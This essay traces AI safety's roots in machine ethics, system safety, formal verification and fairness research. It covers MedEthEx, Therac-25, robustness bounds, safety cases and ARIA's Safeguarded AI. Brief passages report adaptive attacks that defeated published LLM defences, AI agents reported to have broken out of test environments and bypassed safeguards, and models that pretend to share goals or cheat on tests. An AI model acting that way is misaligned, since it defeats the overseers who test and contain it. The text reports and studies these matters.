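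The calculation does not account for rights. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, acknowledge that the theory behind it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Allen and colleagues add that an action's consequences go on without limit, so no program can sum them all.

Bottom-up methods don't require choosing a moral theory, but they have other problems. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots should search the web for common opinions about an action, reasoning that most people behave ethically without studying ethics. But users may well want a robot to behave better than the average person. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. It produced plausible verdicts on new cases but could not produce reasons for them, and Guarini concluded that a machine would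 also need principles. Allen and colleagues note that upbringing does not reliably produce moral people, which suggests that a similar process may also be unreliable for machines. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen favoured a hybrid, in which a machine learns from experience within a framework of principles or virtues.

### A medical adviser that learned a rule

The Andersons and Armen's second program, MedEthEx, was such a hybrid. It began with duties taken from moral philosophy and learned from examples how to settle conflicts between them. They gave it one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient.

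The choice involves three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty. For harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably cause severe harm that could have been prevented. Benefit is scored similarly. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous when the patient understands enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

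The dilemma has 18 versions, because there are three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The researchers trained the program on four of them. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for trying again, then the score for accepting.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, −2 | +2, −2 | −1, +2 | Accept |
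| A drug that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he believes he has no cancer | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | 0, 0 | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues rejected the obvious method, which is to give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores, as too crude. Their own cases support this, because no set of positive weights produces both the chemotherapy verdict and the antibiotic verdict. If *h*, *b* and *a* are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, the chemotherapy verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* to exceed 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* to exceed 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* must be greater than *h* + *b*.

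They used inductive logic programming instead, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The four verdicts served as positive examples, and the same cases with the actions swapped served as negative ones. The program began with the rule that every action is better than every other, then narrowed it until it fitted all eight. It ended with four conditions, and one action is better than another if it meets any of them:

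- It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
- It trails by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 1 on harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It leads by at least 3 on benefit and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Under the rule, the worker should challenge a patient's decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit. This means accepting the decision in all nine versions with a fully autonomous patient, and in two of the other nine. In the remaining seven, the worker should try again. The researchers report that the rule gave the correct answer in all 14 versions that were not used to derive it.

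A new patient, in too much pain to think clearly, might refuse an injection that would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. Trying again scores +1 on harm, 0 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. Trying again therefore leads by 2 on harm and trails by 2 on autonomy, which meets the third condition. If the worker decides that the patient is thinking clearly after all, accepting scores +2 on autonomy and leads by 3 on that duty, so the worker should accept the refusal under the first condition.

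A single point reversed the advice, and the health worker supplied it. Much of the moral difficulty in such cases is judging whether a frightened or devout patient is deciding freely, and MedEthEx takes that judgment as an input. The 14 correct answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the verdicts they were checked against came from the same sources as the training cases: the project's own ethicist and a book by two bioethicists.

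The method fails when ethicists disagree. If two of them give opposite verdicts on cases with identical scores, no rule can cover every positive example and exclude every negative one. Anderson and colleagues accepted that the program could learn only where experts agreed, and chose medicine partly because medical ethicists agree more than ethicists in most other fields. They left out a fourth duty, justice, and hoped to find out later whether bioethicists agreed about it.

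The Andersons had started with an adviser because they expected the public to accept a machine that gives advice more readily than one that acts, and because an adviser could leave the hardest decisions to people. They then used the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The scores change as the hours pass, and EthEl contacts an overseer once the rule favours doing so. This assumes that reporting a patient is morally equivalent to trying again to persuade him, which many patients would dispute. Meier, Hein and colleagues later built an adviser at the Technical University of Munich for a wider range of medical dilemmas (*METHAD*).

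### The case for machine ethics as a founder

The best case for machine ethics as a founder of AI safety rests on its methods. Its researchers treated a machine's values as something to specify, program and test, and they had working programs by 2005. They were also concerned with safety. The first reason Anderson and colleagues give for their work is "to avert possible harmful behavior from increasingly autonomous machines". Allen and colleagues wrote that this meant "something more than traditional product safety", because a machine that has to minimise harm must be able to recognise harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly.

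Machine ethicists have claimed less than this. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Michael Anderson says that he and Susan Leigh Anderson came up with the idea of machine ethics at the turn of the century, and their interviewers call them its originators. Waldrop's article and Danielson's programs are older than that, so the Andersons' strongest claim is to have organised the field.

Many people who now work on AI safety would also say that these researchers missed the main danger. Allen and colleagues assured readers that advanced robots will not "enslave or exterminate us, in the best traditions of science fiction". Michael Anderson says that the Andersons kept to immediate, practical problems in the hope of convincing critics who dismissed machine ethics as science fiction. This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described. It probably helped the field get a hearing, but it also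 left the study of superhuman machines to other people.

### Yampolskiy's objection

In his 2011 paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who claims to have named AI safety, called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove their own safety, even while repeatedly improving themselves.

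Yampolskiy and Fox expand the argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that most papers in machine ethics only debate which school of ethics to program, and that no single code could satisfy all of humanity. The papers also deal with machines of roughly human ability or less, but a much more intelligent machine could get around any rule people imposed on it. Passing a moral Turing test would provide little reassurance, since the test measures how well a machine predicts human answers and doesn't show whether it will act on them.

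Yampolskiy and Fox would have engineers contain such machines and restrict what people ask them. In one of their examples, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test, and asks the machine which to test first. The answer is too short to hide much in, and a bad one would waste three years. They regard containment as a stopgap and ultimately want a mathematical proof that a machine will stay safe through thousands of generations of self-improvement.

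They concede that such a proof may be impossible. A single bug could undo it, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. They also conclude that constraints on behaviour will not be enough, because the machine "must want to cooperate" and must have safe goals from the start. This concession largely answers the original objection, because someone has to decide which goals are safe and put them into the machine, which is close to the problem the machine ethicists had set themselves.

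Yampolskiy drew too sharp a line between proof and ethics. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, who worked in machine ethics, wanted formal proofs that a robot would take only permissible actions. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson doubted that people would accept systems built by deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless someone could guarantee their ethical behaviour. Yampolskiy's earlier abstract had proposed replacing philosophy with engineering, but he and Fox later wrote of the need "to supplement philosophy" with engineering.

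Others used the term "machine ethics" for a broader subject. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, looked for a machine ethics suited to AI that rapidly improves itself. Arvan, in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, treated human control over AI and the alignment of its goals with human values as problems within machine ethics.

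Philosophers still dispute whether anyone should build moral machines. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the attempt rests on a mistaken view of what ethics is. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply to several recent critics that robots are entering rich social settings where they will need moral skills. That reply is persuasive for a care robot in someone's home, but it is weaker against Yampolskiy, who worried about a machine that has moral skills and does not use them.

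### Constitutions and character training

Language models have weakened the objection Moor found most serious, that machines lack everyday knowledge. They learn much of this knowledge from their training text, so a developer can now state a principle in ordinary English and expect the model to apply it to cases nobody scored in advance.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow a short list of written principles. The model drafted an answer, criticised it against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and these choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. The method combines top-down principles with learned behaviour, much like the hybrids that Wallach and Allen had recommended.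 Anthropic's later constitution for its model Claude also explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Character training aims at general traits, such as honesty, so it is closer to Aristotle's virtue ethics than to Bentham's utilitarian calculation.

A written constitution does not determine what a trained model will do. Yampolskiy and Fox's point about prediction and motivation also applies here, because a model could learn to give good advice without following it. MedEthEx had a visible rule, so anyone could work out in advance what it would advise in all 18 versions of its dilemma, but nobody can do this for a language model.

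These methods resemble machine ethics, but that does not show that they descend from it. Bai and colleagues built on recent research into language models and human feedback, and their references do not seem to include Moor, the Andersons, Wallach or Allen. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021) has a clearer link to the field. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether language models could predict people's judgments about justice, duties, virtues and well-being. They found that the models had a promising but incomplete ability to do so, and presented this as progress in "machine ethics".

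## Safety engineering, formal verification and robustness

Engineers built devices like the ground-proximity alarms Moor discusses without thinking of them as ethical agents. System safety, formal verification and robustness research share a concern with the worst case. A machine that works 99,999 times in 100,000 may still be unacceptable if the one failure kills someone.

### Therac-25 and system safety

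Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and several died. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. Without the target, that beam would hit the patient directly. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" within a few seconds. The software missed corrections finished during the roughly eight seconds the machine's magnets took to set, so one part of the machine was set for X-rays and another for electrons. The screen showed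 "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. The operator was used to harmless error messages and pressed the key to proceed, so the machine fired again. The patient should have received about 180 rads, but later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but its separate hardware interlocks cut the beam when parts were in the wrong position, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. The manufacturer's safety analysis covered broken parts but not programming errors. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different bug. A counter returned to zero every 256th time it advanced, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero.

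Leveson and Turner pointed out that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By ordinary standards it was reliable, and the manufacturer took this to mean it was safe. Leveson later turned the point into a general rule: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, quotes it as the first of seven lessons for AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), gives an example of each half. An accurate facial recognition system can work perfectly for people who use it to persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, yet aviation can use them safely because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

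A single part can be reliable, but safety depends on how all the parts work together, including the people. Leveson therefore asks engineers to start from hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. On the Therac-25, the hazard was a strong beam with no target in its path. Designers could have used an interlock to prevent that state without knowing which bugs would cause it.

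Dobbe also describes Leveson's four conditions for keeping a process under control. The controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a correct model of how it works. The operator in Tyler had the right goal and could stop the treatment, but the display was wrong, and she wrongly believed that a paused machine had done no harm. Wiener had made the same point about operators who have an off switch but do not know when to use it.

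Dobbe's main example from AI is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that both drivers had made errors, but it also found that Tesla's design let people stop paying attention for long periods and that the system could not recognise a crossing truck at all. Either a better camera or a rule against using Autopilot on roads where trucks cross might have prevented the crash.

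### Specification and proof

Engineers who use formal verification try to prove something about every case a program could face, whereas testing covers only some of them. They need a specification, which is an exact statement of what must be true, and a mathematical model of the system. For a lift, the specification might be that the doors never open while it is moving. The verifier lists every state the lift's controller can be in and every step between those states, then shows that no sequence of steps leads to the lift moving with its doors open. Engineers have long used such methods on aircraft controllers and medical devices. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds the standard caution that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. For example, if a technician has wired the door sensor backwards, the lift is dangerous even though the proof is still correct.

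Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni brought this way of thinking to AI agents in a 1994 paper, "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)". They built programs that carried out errands on a computer network, and they expected society to reject such programs unless there was a credible way to make them safe. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it deletes irreplaceable files. Asimov's first law forbids harm without defining it, so Weld and Etzioni had users write specific conditions in logic. The agent must never violate a "dont-disturb" condition, such as one protecting files with no backup. If it disturbs a "restore" condition, it must put things back by the end. Their program searched for plans that met both kinds of condition. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its world, that every action had a predictable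 result, and that nobody else was changing anything.

Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked on verifying agents that learn. Learning makes verification harder because each change to the agent may invalidate the last proof. In papers from 1998 onwards, she represented an agent's plan as a set of states with permitted moves between them and checked it against safety properties. The agent then adapted its plan by a process modelled on evolution. A program checked the new plan and repaired it if necessary. Gordon's main results were proofs that some kinds of change can never break certain properties, so the agent can save time by making them without another check. For example, removing a move from a plan cannot open a new route to a forbidden state.

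Gordon had thus worked on a small version of the problem that Yampolskiy and Fox later posed for self-improving machines. Yampolskiy cited her papers as concrete work that had already begun, which is better evidence of inheritance than resemblance alone. But her plans had few enough states for a computer to check, and today's neural networks have too many.

### A network small enough to check by hand

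A neural network that classifies images has no list of states, but researchers can still specify some of its behaviour, usually a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, for a small distance ε, if it gives the same label to every input *x*′ whose numbers each differ from the corresponding numbers in *x* by at most ε. For a photograph, this means that nobody can change the label by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker.

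Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two hidden units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The units and the final score are:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The network outputs "cat" if *s* is positive and "dog" otherwise. At the input (2, 1), *h*₁ is 3, *h*₂ is 1 and *s* is 2, so the output is "cat". One can check whether the output stays the same for nearby inputs by working out the lowest and highest value each quantity could take, layer by layer.

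| Quantity | Range if ε = 0.25 | Range if ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| *x*₂ | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| *h*₁ | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| *h*₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.2 |
| *s* | 1 to 3 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

For ε = 0.25, the score is at least 1, which proves that the answer is "cat" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. For ε = 0.6, the network is still robust, but the method can't prove it because the lower bound on the score is −0.4. That bound is too low because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ to be 1.4, with the highest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ to be 2.6, and no single input can meet both conditions.

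An exact check avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. With ε = 0.6, *h*₁ is always positive, so only *h*₂ can be on or off. If it is on, *s* equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂), or 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.8. If it is off, *s* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 1.8. The answer is "cat" in both cases. The same reasoning works for any ε below 1, while interval bounds give a proof only below 0.5.

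One undecided unit produced two cases here. Each additional one can double the number, so thirty could produce more than a billion, and large networks have far more than thirty. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network probably does not exist. Their tool, Reluplex, worked on networks with 300 ReLUs each, from an experimental system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Computing interval bounds takes little more time than running the network twice, but the bounds usually get looser with every layer. Most practical tools combine interval bounds with exact checking, splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose.

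Another approach, randomised smoothing, provides a guarantee that is very likely to hold but not certain. In the method, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the original image can overturn it, except with a tiny probability that the user chooses. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images, and only against small changes.

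### Adversarial examples and unfamiliar data

Researchers took up robustness because neural networks turned out to lack it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network misclassify it, and found changes too small for people to see. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the altered photographs, so the fault was not limited to one badly trained network.

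Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation the next year. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who moves every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Each change is too small to notice, but their effects on the score add up. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, so ordinary testing does not find the problem.

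Similar failures can occur without an attacker when the inputs a system receives in use differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals, a network could do well in training partly by recognising the hospital. Robustness proofs for the training images would not have revealed this, because they cover only slightly altered copies of those images, not new X-rays from another hospital.

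The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for input changes that fool the network and train it to resist them. An attacker could fool the networks of 2013 almost every time. By 2025, the best networks on a standard test with small images classified roughly three in four correctly under attack, and well over nine in ten otherwise. This progress covers only tiny changes to pixels.

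Language models are harder to defend, because an attacker can write anything. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. They read about each defence, adapted their attacks to it, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on tests with older attacks.

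*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on language models, finds that monitoring the system while it runs is the only approach with demonstrated use in deployed products. Its guarantees cover only one step or a few. In one of the studies, a monitor blocked most of the individually unsafe actions of agents that handled transactions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. This is consistent with Leveson's view that a sequence of acceptable steps can still end in a hazard. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

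### The charge of borrowed vocabulary

Safety engineers complain that safety was already a discipline, and that AI companies took its words without its methods. They do not usually claim to have founded AI safety. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. In engineering terms, alignment is a requirement, a statement of what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm a system may cause even when it does what its makers intended.

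Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause crashes. The distinction is useful, but it is a weaker criticism of alignment researchers than she suggests. Many of them want machines to do what people really want, which includes not hitting anyone during a turn. The criticism applies better to a company that calls a model safe because the model follows the company's instructions.

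Safety cases provide the most detailed evidence for the charge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have adopted the term for AI models. Most of this work builds on two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, which justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

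Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reply that this record counts only if the method stays the same. In aviation, engineers begin the safety case with the design and keep revising it until the aircraft goes out of service. AI safety cases are mostly about whether a finished model is fit for release, and they rely on tests for dangerous abilities. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticise a template for arguing that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, because it relies on test results alone and doesn't explain how they support the claim. They grant that the testing is rigorous and could be an important part of a proper safety case.

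Khlaaf made a broader attack in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The paper argues that using old safety terms with new meanings makes new systems seem to meet old standards, and calls this "safety revisionism". In cybersecurity, for example, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use "red-teaming" to mean looking for prompts that produce harmful answers, which the paper compares to ordinary stress testing.

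Khlaaf and Myers West consider the lack of a numerical risk limit the most serious omission in AI companies' safety frameworks. For the strictest of the four levels in one common engineering scheme, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the older practice of setting numerical limits to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, a risk he thought people already accepted in daily life. He also held that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and leave it to others to decide which are acceptable.

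*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that AI companies' frameworks, and the laws built on them, resemble security more than safety. It defines security as enforcing a policy written by a system's owner, and safety as keeping risk to a level that society will tolerate. A company can therefore keep its model within the rules without showing that the rules protect anyone.

The borrowing is easy to document because the AI papers on safety cases cite the engineers, but it is harder to show why the meanings changed. Khlaaf and Myers West blame people with an interest in selling AI to armed forces. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, find that "safety" has spread to new kinds of harm, such as injustice and extinction, and to milder ones, such as damage to mental wellbeing. They attribute this partly to changes in the technology and do not judge whether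 it is progress. Safety engineers also stand to gain from the charge, since it implies that companies should hire them.

The engineers have a strong claim to have developed methods that AI safety now uses, or says it uses, but a much weaker claim to have started the field. AI developers took up safety cases in 2024, when AI safety already had a name, institutions and money. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* goes further than the engineers by tracing today's safety cases to Leveson's 1995 book, but by Feakins and colleagues' account, safety cases were already thirty years old by then.

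### Machines without a fixed purpose

Defenders of the AI companies reasonably reply that hazard analysis starts from what a machine is for and where it will be used. The Therac-25 treated cancer patients in hospitals, so an engineer could list what might go wrong there. A general-purpose language model may help one person with a poem and another with medication or a power station's software, and its developers do not know in advance how it will be used.

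The engineers agree about the difficulty. Khlaaf writes that the risk of such models has become "intractable" to evaluate because they lack a defined range of uses. *Safe AI* (2022) finds that fixed lists of checks do not work well for AI systems, and that engineers still lack an adequate framework for the next generation. It suggests that, for now, they can sometimes put a conventional monitor beside the AI and switch to a simpler system when the monitor detects trouble. This suits a car, which can slow down and stop, but it is harder to say what the simpler system would be for a model that gives advice on any subject.

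They disagree with the companies about what should follow. Khlaaf would borrow from self-driving cars the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to behave properly. A shuttle bus might be approved only for certain roads, in daylight and at low speed. Developers would describe similar conditions for each use of a language model and assess the hazards within them. Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, citing what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel and concrete limit what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limits, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe would use simpler models or other tools in many dangerous settings.

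Feakins and colleagues think some hazards can be named without knowing every way a model will be used. Their case study starts with the hazards of a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and of a model only pretending to share its developers' goals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends system safety engineering that covers the wider setting in which a model works. Dobbe welcomed this recommendation but noted that the report's summary left it out, and that most of the report's remedies were still technical changes to models.

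The reply shows that companies could not simply apply the old methods tomorrow, but it does less to excuse them. The methods need a known purpose, and companies chose to sell models without one. Regulators would not normally approve a plane whose maker could not say where it would fly, even if that made the analysis too hard. However, *What Is AI Safety?* objects that if AI safety were only a branch of safety engineering, it would exclude some projects that aim to prevent harm. Work on dangers that no current system poses would probably be the hardest to include.

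### The specification gap

Verification has a similar problem, because a proof needs an exact statement and nobody can write one for "harmless". The proof for the small network above established only that its answer would stay "cat" for nearby inputs. If the original input was really a picture of a dog, the proof would still hold, and the network would be wrong about the nearby inputs too. Researchers use this local property because they can write it down, while nobody has a formula for what a cat looks like.

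In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme around this difficulty. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof others can check that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that its chance of failing is below some limit. They argue that above a certain level of danger, developers should have to provide such evidence, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do.

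*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formal verification among its recommendations. In one version, an AI system would write what it has learned as ordinary code, which people can verify. The document illustrates the limits of this with a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method down as a program, but cannot write down how she recognises her mother.

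The largest test has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments to allow powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals against a specification.

The plan changed in November 2025. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by ARIA, explains that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA no longer needed to pay a special team to train models for the work. The agency cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed. The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by the programme's present director, Nora Ammann, moves the £18 million for training models to tools for mathematical modelling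 and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's first area of application is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's favourite test case was a formally verified firewall. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, with money still available for cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

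So the programme has moved from proving that powerful AI is safe to using AI to prove that other things are safe. This is a sensible retreat to problems that can be specified more precisely. For example, engineers can say exactly which network traffic a firewall should block. Earlier work also shows that verifying such systems can succeed. A US military research programme used verified components, such as the small operating-system core seL4, in vehicles including a manned helicopter, and the components held up against expert attackers.

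Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier, people will have to put their trust in the specifications and assumptions, which they must check carefully themselves. One part of the programme studies how the people affected by a system could agree on the risks they will accept. Proofs cannot answer that question, which Starr wanted to leave to democratic politics.

Asking a language model to write the specification does not yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when programs translate ordinary language into formal logic, the result is usually grammatical but often has the wrong meaning, so a proof built on it gives false confidence. The survey also finds that no current method combines guarantees that always hold, coverage of all cases, large scale, a link to real-world meaning and a system that is still useful. Some limits would remain even with more computing power.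 *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed and trustworthy verification system will be unable to settle some cases, because those cases contain more information than its rules can capture.

### Proofs written by machines

The effort needed to formally verify software has fallen quickly. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years verifying some 8,700 lines of code, and effort on that scale is one reason most software has no proof. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding agents will make verification practical for much more of the software AI developers depend on.

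Recent results in mathematics show how far AI has come. Gil Kalai organised open online collaborations on two famous mathematical problems, in 2010 and 2015, but neither solved its problem. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to both. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes one of the problems, which concerns walks along the edges of many-sided solids. On a cube, getting from one corner to any other takes at most three edges. OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that in any number of dimensions the longest necessary walk grows fairly slowly with the number of dimensions and sides.

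Few people can have read the whole proof, but they don't need to, because Lean, a program for checking proofs, has confirmed that each step follows from the ones before. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she has not looked at the argument but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released two disproofs of another famous conjecture, about four-dimensional shapes. Only one had a Lean proof. Morrison (2026) jokes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the other might therefore be "nonsense", though it uses tools that Morrison helped to invent.

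Proof checkers matter for safety because they let people accept work from a machine they neither understand nor trust. Wiener feared that the operators of a fast machine would find out too late what it had done. A proof checker addresses that fear in one narrow area, since it is also fast and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Dalrymple adds that an AI system in training can learn to cheat on tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case.

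Mathematicians, however, had agreed on what the Hirsch conjecture meant long before anyone settled it. Huiberts also warns against reading too much into the result. The conjecture matters because the simplex method, a standard way of planning the best use of limited resources, moves from corner to corner of such a solid. The disproof rules out a guarantee of speed for the textbook version of the method. But she calls that version a gross oversimplification of the software people use, which makes small adjustments to the problem as it runs. She and her colleagues had already proved that one such adjustment makes the method fast, so the disproof is correct but changes nothing for people who use the software. A verified AI system could also differ from its mathematical model, but in that case the difference could make the system less safe than the proof suggests.

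## Fairness and accountability research

Fairness and accountability researchers ask who suffers from the mistakes of automated systems already in use. Some of their predecessors asked this decades before the field had a name.

### Predecessors

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum reported that John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum argued that handing certain decisions to computers would be morally wrong even if computers could make them.

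Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in 1981 among researchers in Palo Alto who feared that computer errors could start a nuclear war. They campaigned against President Reagan's planned missile shield, arguing that nobody could test its software under real conditions. That argument concerns safety engineering as much as fairness, though the group later turned to privacy.

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) is a closer predecessor. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 systems and defined bias as systematic and unfair discrimination against some people in favour of others. They found three sources. Preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias from the limits of the machine, and emergent bias from the way people use it. For example, a program that matched new doctors to hospitals was designed when few of them were married to each other, and it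 later served couples badly. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted engineers to judge a system by its freedom from bias as well as by its reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

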